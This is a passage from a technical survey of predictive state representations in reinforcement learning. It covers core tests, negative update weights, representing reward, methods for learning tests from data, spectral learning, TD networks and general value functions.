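Littman and colleagues point out that two tests, *r1* and *f0r1*, are enough for the float/reset system if the agent starts in the rightmost cell and the update can be nonlinear. As the agent floats, the two predictions go through (1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.375), (0.375, 0.375) and so on. No pair repeats, so the current pair determines how many times the agent has floated and what the next pair will be. But the agent would need something like a lookup table to get from one pair to the next. The number of core tests therefore depends on what arithmetic the agent may use as well as on the environment.

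Littman and colleagues also suggest that linear PSRs may sometimes be much smaller than POMDPs. Their example is several separate POMDPs running side by side. Each added POMDP multiplies the number of combined hidden states, but they argue that it would only add to the number of core tests. They call the advantage "apparent", and the caution seems right. If two independent systems show a 1 with probabilities *x* and *y*, the probability that both show a 1 is *x* times *y*, and no fixed weighted sum of *x* and *y* equals that product. A linear PSR would therefore need core tests for the combinations too, and their number multiplies as the number of hidden states does.

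The ten-bit register has the same difficulty. Rivest and Schapire's robot needs only 20 values because it eventually knows each one for certain. A linear PSR has to cover every state of uncertainty, and its tests include observations along the way. For each possible content of the register, there is a ten-step test that rotates all the way round, checks every bit, and succeeds only from that content. The test's column therefore contains a single 1. These 1,024 columns are independent, so the linear PSR needs 1,024 core tests, which equals the number of states in the POMDP and is the most the theorem allows.

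### Negative weights

The float update can have a negative weight, −0.0625, because the weights of a PSR are whatever coefficients make one column of outcomes equal to a combination of others. In a belief update, by contrast, every number is a probability, and the agent only adds and multiplies them. Each entry in the predictive state has an exact meaning as the probability of an experiment's result, but the weights used to update it can't be interpreted as probabilities.

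Negative numbers also let predictive models describe processes that no finite set of hidden states can. Jaeger showed this for systems without actions, where the usual hidden-state model is the hidden Markov model. If all the numbers in one of his models are zero or positive, some hidden Markov model gives exactly the same predictions, but if some are negative, there may be no such model. His example is a "probability clock" with two outputs, *a* and *b*. Every *b* sends the clock back to its starting state. During an unbroken run of *a*'s, the chance of another *a* rises and falls in a cycle of about six steps. The model's state vector turns by one radian at each step, and because a full turn is an irrational number of radians, the cycle never repeats exactly. No hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can reproduce this. A predictive state needs three numbers: the probabilities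 that the next two outputs are *aa*, that they are *ab*, and that the next output is *b*.

By the 2001 theorem, every finite POMDP has a linear PSR that is no larger. The converse is false, because some small linear PSRs have no equivalent finite POMDP.

This generality makes a model harder to check. A hidden Markov model is valid if its probabilities are non-negative and add up to one where they should. A model with negative entries must never assign a negative probability to any sequence of observations, and Jaeger had no general way to decide whether a given set of matrices meets that requirement. An agent whose weights are slightly off may therefore compute a "probability" below zero.

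### What the state leaves out

If two hidden states give the same probabilities for every test, their rows in *U* are identical, and multiplying *b(h)* by *U* merges them. This loses nothing needed to predict observations. But an agent usually seeks reward as well, and the merged states can give different rewards. Littman and colleagues set reward aside because they were concerned only with prediction.

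A box has a hidden switch that is either on or off. The agent can *flip* the switch, which has no visible effect, or *press* a button, which gives a reward of 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. The agent's sensor reads 0 at every step. If the agent knows the switch starts off and flips it once, its belief state changes from certainty that the switch is off to certainty that it is on, so it should press. Its predictive state, however, never changes, because in both positions every test that consists only of zeros succeeds and every other test fails. No function of the predictive state, linear or not, can therefore give the reward for pressing. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, prove that PSRs can fail in this way, using an environment that, like this box, has only one possible observation.

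They also give an exact condition for when a linear PSR can represent expected reward. If *R_a* is the column of rewards that action *a* brings in each hidden state, the expected reward after history *h* is *b(h)·R_a*. A linear PSR can only compute a weighted sum of its predictions, *p(h)·w*, which equals *b(h)Uw*. The two agree for every belief state only if *Uw = R_a*, so the reward column for each action has to be a weighted sum of the columns of *U*. A PSR with as many core tests as hidden states always meets this condition, because *n* independent columns can be combined to make any column of length *n*. The float/reset system therefore meets it, but compact PSRs, which have fewer core tests than hidden states, may not.

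Their main example is a delivery task in which an agent moves left and right along five cells. It picks up a load at the left end if it has none, and puts down any load it is carrying at the right end, earning 1 each time it does either. It can see whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The task has ten hidden states (five positions, each with or without a load) but only five core tests. One is "go right and see the corridor, then go left and see the loading end", which succeeds only from the left end. Carrying a load doesn't affect any observation, so every test gives the same result with or without one. But at the left end, an empty-handed agent earns 1 and a loaded agent earns nothing.

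Baisero and Amato compute the best least-squares approximation to the true rewards that the PSR can express. It gives a reward of 0.5 at each end of the corridor, whether or not the agent is loaded. The best policy under the true rewards is to shuttle back and forth, but under the approximate rewards it is to go to one end and stay there. The error is also hard to see when the approximate reward is written as weights on the five tests, which are a string of 0.5s and −0.5s. It showed only when Baisero and Amato translated the weights back into rewards for hidden states.

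To find out how common the problem is, they checked 63 small POMDPs, most of them from a standard online collection. Eight failed the condition. In six of the eight they could compute optimal policies in reasonable time, and they ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The average returns under the true rewards were:

| Problem | Optimal policy | Policy from approximate PSR rewards | Random policy |
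|---|---|---|---|
| heaven/hell | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| line4-2goals | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| load/unload | 4.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| paint | 3.3 | 0.0 | −4.2 |
| parr | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| stand-tiger | 49.2 | 0.0 | −122.3 |

Baisero and Amato describe the effect as catastrophic, which is fair for the delivery task (load/unload), where the PSR's policy does worse than acting at random, and for three of the others. In parr the loss is small, and in line4-2goals the choice of policy makes no difference. The other 55 problems met the condition, so a plain PSR can represent their rewards exactly. Researchers had assembled these problems for other purposes, and eight failures out of 63 are little evidence of how often the failure would arise in a larger environment.

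### Adding reward to the state

Earlier researchers treated the reward as one more observation, so that tests could include it. This lets a PSR represent reward functions that it otherwise couldn't, but Baisero and Amato object that it changes the problem. A designer may be able to supply rewards during training but not once the agent is in use. An agent that observes its rewards can also infer things from them. In the delivery task, a reward at the left end would reveal that the agent had arrived empty-handed, which the original task keeps hidden. The objection is weaker for the kind of agent Sutton describes, which keeps learning from reward for as long as it runs and so has to receive it anyway.

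Their own solution is the reward-predictive state representation, or R-PSR. It replaces tests with what they call intents. An intent is a test *q* followed by one final action *z*, and its value is the probability that the test succeeds multiplied by the expected reward of taking *z* afterwards:

$$r(qz \mid h) = p(q \mid h)\; R(hq, z)$$

They then add a dummy action that the agent can never take and define its reward as 1 in every state. If an intent ends in the dummy action, its value is the probability of the test, as in an ordinary PSR. If the test part is empty and the final action is real, its value is the expected immediate reward for that action. The values of intents can therefore express predictions of both observations and rewards.

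The rest of the theory still applies, and the update has the same form. Each intent has an outcome vector with one entry for each hidden state. A similar search collects intents with independent columns, and it can't collect more of them than there are hidden states. For the delivery task, an R-PSR needs more than five entries because the five tests can't express the reward column. The extra entries hold the information about the load that the PSR discarded. In all six problems, the R-PSR's policies earned the same reward as the optimal POMDP policies, apart from sampling noise in stand-tiger.

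Baisero and Amato derived their R-PSRs from known POMDPs and left finding core intents from an agent's own data for later work. They still consider the R-PSR grounded because none of its entries refers to a hidden state. This is true of the entries' definitions, but if the rewards stop when training ends, one of the situations they designed it for, the agent can keep checking the entries that are plain test probabilities but not the ones that predict reward.

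## Learning the tests and their updates from experience

Littman and colleagues' search for core tests uses the outcome matrix, which has a row for every hidden state. An agent that starts with only its own actions and observations can't build this matrix because it doesn't know the hidden states. James and Singh (2004), in *Learning and Discovery of Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems with Reset*, split the agent's problem into discovery, which means finding a set of core tests, and learning, which they use narrowly to mean finding the weights that update the predictions after each step. In the float/reset system, discovery has to find five tests, and learning has to find all the weights, including the −0.0625 in the update for the longest test.

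Fitting a POMDP to data involves the same two jobs. Someone has to choose the number of hidden states, then estimate how they change and what the agent observes in each. The estimation is usually done with expectation-maximization (EM), which starts from a guessed model, infers which hidden states the agent probably passed through, refits the model to them, and repeats. EM often stops at a local optimum, a model that no small change improves although much better ones exist. Singh, James and Rudary (2004), in *Predictive State Representations*, expected PSRs to be easier to learn and less prone to this problem because they consist entirely of observable quantities.

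### The system-dynamics matrix

Singh and colleagues replaced the hidden states with histories. Their system-dynamics matrix has a row for every possible history and a column for every possible test, and each entry is the probability *p(t | h)* that the test succeeds after that history. The matrix is infinite, but an agent could in principle estimate any entry by experiment. They regard the matrix as the system itself rather than a model of it, because it assumes nothing about what produces the observations.

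A small corner of the matrix for float/reset, starting from the rightmost cell, is:

| History | *r1* | *f0r1* | *f0f0r1* | *f0f0f0r1* | *f0f0f0f0r1* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| *f0* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| *f0f0* | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| *f0f0f0* | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.273 |
| *f0f0f0f0* | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
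| *f0r0* | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Each extra float in the history moves the whole row one place to the left, and a reset restores the first row.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. As with the outcome matrix, the tests for that many independent columns can serve as core tests, because every other column is a weighted sum of those columns. No smaller set of tests would work, because if *k* columns generate all the others, the rank is at most *k*. The rank is therefore the smallest number of core tests that a linear PSR can use.

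For float/reset the rank is five, and the five tests in the table can serve as core tests. After a float, the only prediction that the agent has to calculate is the fifth, which becomes

$$0.0625\,p(r1) - 0.0625\,p(f0r1) - 0.75\,p(f0f0r1) + 0.75\,p(f0f0f0r1) + p(f0f0f0f0r1)$$

At the start this comes to 0.3125, which matches the last entry in the second row. (The published paper attaches the −0.75 to *f0f0f0r1*, where it would cancel the 0.75.)

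The same matrix gives a shorter proof of the 2001 theorem. In a POMDP with *k* hidden states, each row of the matrix is a belief state multiplied by a table of outcomes with *k* rows, so the rank is at most *k*. The matrix for float/reset has a rank of only five but infinitely many distinct rows, so no model with a fixed window can capture it, because such a model has only finitely many distinct rows.

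Rank measures only linear dependence. Singh and colleagues report that a nonlinear PSR can describe a rotating register of *k* bits with *k* + 1 core tests, or 11 for the ten-bit register. A method that looks for linearly independent columns would have to find 1,024 tests for the same register.

### Counting after a reset

James and Singh based the first discovery algorithm for PSRs on this matrix. They assumed that the agent can reset the system to its starting point at any time, so it can experience the same history repeatedly. The agent estimates an entry as the fraction of times the test succeeded when it took the test's actions after that history. A single run provides evidence for several entries. If the agent takes two steps after a reset, it gets evidence about a one-step test and a two-step test from the start, and about another one-step test after the first step.

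The algorithm starts with all histories and tests of up to one step and estimates that block of the matrix. It finds the block's rank, keeps that many independent tests and histories, adds every one-step extension of them, and estimates the larger block. It repeats these steps until the rank is the same twice in a row. Tests that are independent in a block are also independent in the full matrix, so with perfect estimates every test it finds is a core test.

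The agent then learns the weights by solving linear equations. For each action *a* and observation *o*, it has an estimate of *p(ao | h)* after each history it kept, and each estimate must equal *p(h) · m_ao*. There are as many equations as unknown weights, so inverting the block of core predictions gives *m_ao*. The agent finds the weights for "*a*, *o*, then a core test" in the same way.

Errors in the estimates make rank harder to calculate, because columns that should be identical will differ slightly and nearly every column will look independent. James and Singh use singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of a set of perpendicular directions. A matrix has as many non-zero singular values as its rank, but noise makes the others slightly larger than zero. The algorithm therefore counts only the singular values above a cutoff, which is higher when there are fewer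 samples. James and Singh set the cutoff high because wrongly including a test can introduce serious errors into the equations, which is worse than the loss of accuracy from missing one.

James and Singh tried the algorithm on eight small simulated systems with between 2 and 11 core tests, using at least 1,000 samples for each estimate. It found all the core tests in six of them. It found three out of seven in a system called network, and three out of five in float/reset. The float/reset model was still fairly accurate, with a typical error of about 0.015 in the probability of the next observation. When they supplied all five tests and the algorithm learned only the weights, the squared error was about ten thousand times smaller.

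The table helps explain why the last two tests are hard to find. The determinant of a square block is zero if its columns are dependent. For the top-left block, it is 1/4 with two tests, 1/64 with three, 1/4,096 with four, and about one in a million with five. The fourth and fifth tests add new information, but so little that ordinary counting errors can hide it.

More data would solve that problem, but the stopping rule can fail even with perfect estimates. In James and Singh's counterexample, the system cycles through five states, producing a 1 at every fifth step and a 0 at all others. Histories of up to two steps followed by tests of up to two steps never reach the first 1, so every column in the block is all ones or all zeros. The rank is one in both rounds, and the algorithm stops with one core test instead of five.

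### Learning from one long run

Few agents outside a simulation can go back to the start on demand. In *Learning Predictive State Representations in Dynamical Systems Without Reset*, Wolfe, James and Singh (2005) let the agent learn from a single unbroken run by treating every point in the run as a fresh start. To estimate *p(t | h)*, the agent finds every place where the steps of *h* occurred and the actions of *t* followed, and counts how often the observations of *t* followed too.

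These stretches of experience overlap, so they are not independent samples, and they begin wherever the agent happened to be. Wolfe and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these arbitrary starting points affect only the initial predictive state, while the core tests and update weights are still correct for the original system.

They tested the method, which they call suffix-history, on seven of the same eight systems, leaving out float/reset. The agent acted at random throughout. The table gives the share of core tests it eventually found and roughly how many steps of experience it took to reach that share:

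| System | Actions | Observations | Core tests | Share found | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiger | 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 4,000 |
| paint | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 4,000 |
| cheese maze | 4 | 7 | 11 | 82% | 32,000 |
| network | 4 | 2 | 7 | 43% | 2,048,000 |
| bridge repair | 12 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1,024,000 |
| shuttle | 3 | 5 | 7 | 100% | 1,024,000 |
| 4×3 maze | 4 | 6 | 10 | 90% | 1,024,000 |

A million steps is a lot for a system with seven core tests, but PSRs compared well with hidden-state models. Wolfe and colleagues also trained POMDPs by EM. They gave EM an advantage by supplying the correct number of hidden states and scoring it by its lowest error in any of 200 rounds of training and ten trials. Given enough data, suffix-history still predicted better in every system except network. Suffix-history's error kept falling as the run got longer, while EM's hardly changed. EM may have been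 the better choice for short runs.

Discovering the tests seems to have been harder than learning their updates. In the cheese maze, suffix-history did worse than some of the other methods until Wolfe and colleagues specified how many core tests it should find. It then did better than all of them. They also tried a temporal-difference method, which adjusts each prediction towards the one the agent makes a step later instead of waiting for the test to finish. It generally did worse, even though they gave it the tests.

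### The spectral method

Counting methods must check each test separately to determine whether its noisy column is really independent. Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009), in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations*, avoid these checks by using a large set of tests at once and finding combinations of them with a singular value decomposition.

A designer first chooses a set of tests large enough to contain a core set, and groups the possible histories, for example by their last few observations. From its data, the agent estimates a table *P*, in which each entry is the probability that the history falls in a certain group and a certain test then succeeds. It also estimates a table *P_ao* for each action *a* and observation *o*, in which each entry is the probability that the history falls in a certain group, the agent takes *a* and observes *o*, and a certain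 test then succeeds.

The singular value decomposition of *P* ranks combinations of tests by how much of the variation in the table they account for. The agent keeps the top *n* combinations, whose weights form the columns of a matrix *V*. The agent's state is a list of *n* numbers, each a weighted sum of the predictions of all the tests, using the weights in one column of *V*.

The last stage is a regression. For each action and observation, the agent looks for the matrix *B_ao* that best turns the compressed table from before the step into the compressed table from after it:

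$$B_{ao} = V^{\top} P_{ao}\,\left(V^{\top} P\right)^{\dagger}$$

The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The agent updates its state *b* by multiplying it by *B_ao* and dividing the result by the probability of the observation, as in an ordinary PSR.

The procedure doesn't work by improving an initial guess, so it can't get stuck in a local optimum. Boots and colleagues prove that the method is consistent, which means that with unlimited data the estimates converge to a correct model. This is because the table entries are averages, which converge to their true values, and the formulas that turn them into a model preserve that convergence. The proof assumes that the system has a finite rank and that the chosen tests and groups of histories are varied enough to reveal it, and it doesn't show how much data is enough.

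### Coordinates that are no longer tests

The model that comes out is called a transformed PSR. If *p(h)* is the predictive state of an ordinary PSR, written as a column, and *M_ao* is its update matrix, the spectral method returns

$$b(h) = A\,p(h), \qquad B_{ao} = A\,M_{ao}\,A^{-1}$$

for some invertible matrix *A*. The two models make the same predictions, because each *A*⁻¹ cancels the *A* next to it when the agent multiplies the matrices together. But each number in the state is now a mixture of many test predictions.

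The first two columns of the float/reset table show how this changes what the numbers mean. Straight after a reset, the predictions for *r1* and *f0r1* are 1 and 0.5. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are the sum and the difference of these predictions, each divided by √2, and the state becomes 1.061 and 0.354. After one float it is 0.707 and 0, and after two floats 0.619 and 0.088. The value 1.061 can't be the probability that any test succeeds, because it is greater than 1. We could also reverse the sign of the second coordinate, so that it starts at −0.354, and the state would be equally good.

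Boots and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinates of a transformed PSR are not in general probabilities. The agent can still compute the prediction for any test in the original set by multiplying its state by *V*, but a person can't read those predictions directly from the state. This weakens the case for predictive state. The counting methods return entries such as "the probability that a reset gives 1", which an agent can check one at a time. The spectral method gives up that property in order to learn better.

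### A robot that plans with what it has learned

Boots and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot in a square arena, 45 units on each side, with an obstacle in the middle and brightly coloured walls. The robot's only input was a 16-by-16-pixel colour camera, which gave it 768 numbers at each step, so it never received a map or its own position. At each step it could move forward one unit or stay where it was, while turning 15 degrees left or right or not turning at all. Random noise affected both movements and turns.

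The training data were 10,000 runs of seven steps each. Every run began at a random place in the arena, and the robot chose its actions at random. Exact tests are useless with a camera like this, because the robot will almost never see the same image twice. Boots and colleagues therefore replaced tests and histories with measures of similarity. They took 2,000 example sequences of three images from the beginnings of runs and another 2,000 from the ends, then described each new sequence by how closely it resembled the examples. They did the same for single images, using 500 examples. All the examples came from 2,000 runs, and they used the other 8,000 to estimate the tables.

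The learned state had five numbers, the first of which mostly kept the probabilities adding up correctly. Boots and colleagues plotted the second number against the third and coloured each point by the average colour of the image to which the model assigned the highest probability. The points were arranged much like the arena, and a continuous path across the floor became a continuous path in the plot.

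Boots and colleagues then gave the robot a goal. It received a reward of 1,000 for looking straight at the blue wall, a penalty of 1 for hitting any wall, and zero otherwise. They used linear regression to predict these rewards from the five-number state. Perseus, a standard approximate planner, computed the value of the 8,000 states in the training data, looking ten steps ahead, and the robot always took the action with the highest estimated value. The planner used only the learned model, but they tested the resulting policy in the original simulation. They started the robot from 100 random situations and compared its performance with that of a robot that acted at random and with the shortest path found by a search program that was given the robot's true position.

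In the 2009 version of the paper, the robot reached the blue wall in 78 of the 100 trials. In the other 22, it got stuck repeating actions that cancelled out, such as turning left and then right. Its average path length includes only the 78 successful trials. In a later conference version, Boots and colleagues report averages of 12.8 actions for the shortest path, 22.8 for the learned policy and 291.5 for random actions. They don't say how many trials failed, so it is unclear whether the average of 22.8 excludes any trials.

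The learned policy took 78% more actions than the shortest path, which is not very close to optimal, although Boots and colleagues describe it as close. The comparison is harsh, since the search program was given the robot's position and didn't have to account for noise or the time spent turning. The comparison with random actions is more impressive. The robot learned a usable model of its surroundings from raw images and planned with it, which according to Boots and colleagues nobody had done before with a consistent method in an environment this complex. The robot got stuck in 22 of 100 trials, which is a serious fault, but they thought that looking a few steps ahead or adding some randomness would fix it.

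People still did much of the work. They put the robot in a new random place 10,000 times, so it didn't have to explore, and they chose the similarity measures and the size of the state.

### Signs that learning has gone wrong

The easiest fault to notice is a "probability" below zero or above one. Some of the predictions that Wolfe and colleagues scored fell outside this range, even though they forced the entries of the state to stay inside it. Boots and colleagues also get negative estimates when data are limited, and recommend replacing them with a small positive number. This keeps the program running but doesn't correct the weights that produced the negative estimates. Jaeger had no general test for whether a set of matrices is valid, so a model that has produced no negative probabilities so far may still produce one later.

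A rank that changes with the cutoff is another warning sign. Wolfe and colleagues tried three cutoffs, a hundredfold apart, and reported that the least cautious one worked best overall. Boots and colleagues used a state of five numbers for the robot because that was the smallest size that gave good policies. This is a sensible way to build a robot, but it made the size of the state depend on the task as well as on the arena.

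Some tests may occur so rarely in the data that their estimates are unreliable. An agent that chooses at random among six actions will try any particular four-step sequence only once in 1,296 attempts on average, and it must also do so after the right history. Practising a single sequence of actions doesn't solve this, because tests that share one sequence may not distinguish all the states. Singh and colleagues describe a system that moves from its starting state to one of three others. Action *a* can identify only the first of the three, and action *b* only the second. Any action then returns the system to the start, so the agent can't try both on the same visit. A set of tests that all use the same actions will therefore always fail to distinguish two of the states, however long the tests are.

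The agent's own policy can also bias the counts. Suppose a robot looks at a traffic signal that is green half the time, and always gets across when it drives on green. The test "look, see green, drive, get across" has a probability of 0.5. But if the robot drives only on green, the signal was green every time it looked and then drove, so counting gives a probability of 1. The two differ because a PSR predicts what would happen if the agent took the test's actions regardless of what it saw on the way, while this robot decides whether to drive based on the signal.

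Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, avoid the bias by choosing every action at random. An agent can also correct for its policy by importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions the policy was unlikely to choose, but this doesn't work for actions the policy never takes. The bias is a problem for the kind of agent Sutton wants, which learns throughout its life while acting on what it sees.

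### Has learning turned out to be easier?

Consistency was a real advance, but it applies to data that already cover the system. An agent that has to find its own way to the informative situations needs a different guarantee. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations*, prove one for an agent that chooses its own actions in episodes of fixed length. With high probability it finds a policy whose expected reward is within *ε* of the best possible one, after a number of samples of the order of

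$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\;\mathrm{poly}\!\left(d,\ |U_A|,\ \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\ \log N,\ H,\ |A|,\ \log |O|\right)$$

Here *d* is the rank of the system, |*U_A*| is the number of different action sequences in the core tests, *N* measures the size of the family of models the agent considers, *H* is the length of an episode, and |*A*| and |*O*| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. *α* is small when the predictive states after different histories are hard to tell apart. "Poly" means that the requirement grows as some power of these quantities, not exponentially. The requirement depends on |*O*| only through its logarithm, so cameras and other rich sensors are not ruled out.

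Zhan and colleagues say theirs was the first such result for PSRs to compare the agent with the best policy overall. Earlier guarantees covered only special cases, such as policies with a short memory. Zhan and colleagues also construct a process for which the smallest POMDP needs exponentially more hidden states than a PSR needs core tests. This gives some firm support to Littman and colleagues' suggestion about compactness.

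However, the theorem assumes that a core set of tests is given and that the true model is in the family the agent considers. The designer must therefore handle discovery, which went wrong in the experiments of 2004 and 2005. Although the number of samples is polynomial, it could still be impractically large in a system like float/reset, where the last core tests are barely independent and so 1/*α* is large.

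These learning methods have less experimental evidence behind them than theory. Wolfe and colleagues beat EM on six small systems, and Boots and colleagues tested their robot in one simulated room. Shaw and colleagues also compared a spectral PSR with EM, on three small problems: tiger, a T-shaped maze, and a variant of float/reset. They report that EM always settled in a local optimum that still predicted future observations correctly. The model EM learned had the wrong hidden states and transitions, which matters to a person who wants to interpret it but not to an agent that only needs predictions. So the old claim that PSRs avoid local optima holds up, but avoiding them did not always improve predictions.

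Some recent work has aims other than learning PSRs for their own sake. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls predictive state a very active area of research, though the examples it cites are from 2020 and 2021. It also expresses optimism that agents can learn its own version of predictive state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves that an agent that bets well on the outcomes of tests must have a memory that distinguishes histories with different predictive states. But an observer who sees only which side of an even bet the agent takes can't in general recover its predictions, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same bet.

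Shaw and colleagues learn a PSR in order to recover a POMDP from it. They object that a PSR is hard to reuse for a new goal that depends on a hidden state, because the model has no such state to attach the reward to. So they learn a transformed PSR by the spectral method and then look for the matrix *A* that mixed its coordinates. For each action, they add up the update matrices for all the observations, which leaves only the effect of the action on the hidden states. Dividing this out of each update matrix leaves the effect of the observation. The eigenvalues of the result are the probabilities of that observation in the different hidden states, and they find *A* from the eigenvectors. The division works only for actions whose transition matrices can be inverted.

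In one experiment, they chose a new goal after learning was over: keeping the agent in the middle of a short hallway with very noisy observations. When they attached the reward to observations, the planner could not distinguish being in the middle from being lost, and it kept resetting unnecessarily. When they attached it to the recovered middle state, the agent behaved correctly once it had enough data. In a second hallway, where the observations identified the middle clearly, rewarding observations worked well, but rewarding the recovered state did badly until the agent had more data.

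The method can't distinguish hidden states that give the same observations under all the usable actions. Shaw and colleagues prove that in some cases no method could. They construct two POMDPs, based on a three-cell version of float/reset, that differ in how the float action moves the agent between two cells that look alike. Both POMDPs give the same probability for every test, so they have the same PSR, and an agent could float and reset forever without finding out which one describes its world.

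## Stating longer-term and more abstract knowledge as predictions

A robot can express "there is a wall to my left" as a test, but only awkwardly. If the robot turns 30 degrees at a time and the wall is six steps away, the test is to turn left three times, roll forward six times, and feel a bump on the last step. If the wall is seven steps away, that test fails, so the robot needs a separate test for each distance. Each test also has to specify the sensor readings at every step, although most of them have nothing to do with the wall.

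A complete PSR does determine the answer, because the robot could add up the predictions of all the tests in which it turns left, rolls forward and eventually hits something. But complete PSRs are hard to learn, and somebody still has to define "a wall to my left" as that sum. Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, points out that people rarely need to know exactly when something will happen. They want to know whether a door will open if they turn the handle, or whether a ball will go through the hoop if they throw it. Ring also says that nearly all work on PSRs has used only single-step predictions, which is unfair because tests can have many steps, but his point about timing applies to long tests too.

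Tests are also too specific about what the agent observes. Wingate and colleagues partly remedy this by putting wildcards into tests, as Koop (2008) describes in *Investigating Experience*. Their agent handles numbered blocks and has an eye that gives the number of the block it is looking at. If block 12 is on block 14, the actions "find block 12, look down" produce the observations 12 and 14. A test with wildcards covers every pair of blocks, so a proposition like *On(BlockC, BlockA)* becomes a prediction the agent can check. The eye makes this much easier because it identifies each block, which a camera would not do.

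### Predictions about other predictions

In *TD Networks*, Sutton and Tanner let one prediction be about another. Each node in a temporal-difference network (TD network) is a single prediction. Node 1 might predict whether the bump sensor will read 1 at the next step. If node 2 predicts node 1's value at the next step, it predicts whether the sensor will read 1 two steps ahead. Predictions can also be conditional on an action, so a node might predict node 1's value after a left turn.

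These links make up the question network, which defines what each node should predict. A separate answer network computes the predictions from the latest action and observation and the previous predictions. At each step, the agent compares each node's earlier prediction with the target that the question network specifies, and adjusts the answer network to reduce the difference. It skips this update for any node whose prediction was conditional on an action the agent didn't take.

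Sutton and Tanner tried this on a row of seven cells, where a sensor bit was 1 at either end and 0 elsewhere. The agent moved left or right at random, and its network made 30 predictions, one for each sequence of up to four moves. They compared the network with a Monte Carlo method, which waits until the agent has made all the moves in a sequence and then learns from the actual outcome. The typical (root-mean-square) errors of the four-move predictions were:

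| Steps of experience | Monte Carlo | TD network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.285 | 0.185 |
| 200 | 0.196 | 0.062 |
| 300 | 0.139 | 0.017 |
| 400 | 0.093 | 0.000 |

The TD network learned faster because it could use incomplete sequences. To learn what follows "left, right, right, left", the agent only has to go left and look up its current prediction for "right, right, left". The Monte Carlo method learns about the sequence only when the agent happens to make all four moves in order.

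In that experiment, the agent could see its cell number. In a harder version, it saw only the end bit, so the network had to use its own previous predictions as the agent's state. Over 50 runs of 250,000 steps, the errors approached zero. Sutton and Tanner report that TD networks did not always solve other problems completely, and that some problems also needed a longer record of recent observations.

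The meaning of a prediction can also easily become obscure. One node in Sutton and Tanner's example network predicts the average of a sensor bit and another node's prediction, and a third predicts an average that involves yet another prediction. Sutton and Tanner concede that it is hard to say what such nodes predict about the data. Each prediction has an exact definition, and experience can correct it, but a person reading its value would learn very little.

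TD networks can also replace single actions with options. An option is a way of behaving, together with rules for where it can start and when it stops. Koop describes an experiment by Rafols in a square world, eight cells on each side, with walls of different colours. The agent sees only the colour of the square directly in front of it, which is white unless that square is a wall. One option, called *leap*, moves the agent forward until it sees a colour other than white. After 250,000 steps of training, the agent could predict the colour it would see after a leap, however far away the wall was. It could therefore always tell which wall it was facing, even in the middle of the world, where it saw only white. The agent could also use what it had learned in larger worlds, including some too large to learn from scratch.

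### General value functions

Reinforcement learning agents already make one kind of long-term prediction, the value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, extended it to signals other than reward. The question in a general value function (GVF) consists of a signal *r* to add up, a policy *π* that the agent is supposed to follow, and a discount *γ* that controls how far ahead the prediction looks. There can also be a final value *z*, which counts once, when the prediction ends. The correct answer in situation *s* is

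$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(S_{t+1}) + r(S_{t+2}) + \dots + r(S_T) + z(S_T) \;\middle|\; S_t = s,\ \pi,\ \gamma \right]$$

where *T* is the step at which the prediction ends. Each time the agent reaches a new situation, the prediction ends with probability 1 − *γ*. With a constant discount of 0.9, a signal three steps ahead counts for 0.81 of its value, because the prediction has a 0.81 chance of lasting that long. The discount can also vary with the situation. Only the prediction ends, so the agent itself can carry on as before.

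To predict the number of steps until a bump, a designer sets the policy to "drive forward", the signal to 1 at every step, and the final value to 0. The discount is 1 until the bump and 0 when it happens. If the wall is 20 steps away, the correct answer is the sum of twenty 1s, which is 20.

The robot can improve this prediction without reaching the wall. Suppose it predicts 20 steps, drives forward for one step and now predicts 17. The step it took plus the 17 remaining make 18, so the first prediction seems to have been 2 too high. With a learning rate of 0.3, the robot lowers that prediction to 19.4.

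Changing the question slightly can make the answer much harder to read. For example, the signal could be the bump sensor, with a discount of 0.9 until the bump. The answer is then 0.135 if a bump is sure to happen 20 steps from now, but also if there is a 13.5% chance of a bump at the next step and no chance of one later. The robot may need to react quite differently in these two cases.

### Horde and nexting

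A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but its GVFs may concern many different policies. The Horde system learns many GVFs in parallel, each in a small separate learner called a demon. It relies on off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy while following another. For example, a demon that predicts what will happen if the robot drives forward can learn whenever the robot drives forward, for whatever reason.

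Sutton and colleagues ran thousands of demons at once on laptop computers, but each of the two prediction experiments they report used only one. In the first, a demon learned to predict how many steps, of about 30 milliseconds each, the robot would take to reach a wall. Its predictions matched the actual counts well. They defined reaching an obstacle as an infrared proximity sensor's reading passing a threshold, so an obstacle that reflected infrared poorly could stop the robot without ending the count.

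In the second experiment, a demon predicted how long the robot's wheels would take to stop. Sutton and colleagues moved the robot from carpet into mid-air and then onto a wooden floor, and the predictions adapted each time, although nobody told the robot that the floor had changed. Sutton had called for this kind of self-correction in his notes of 2001.

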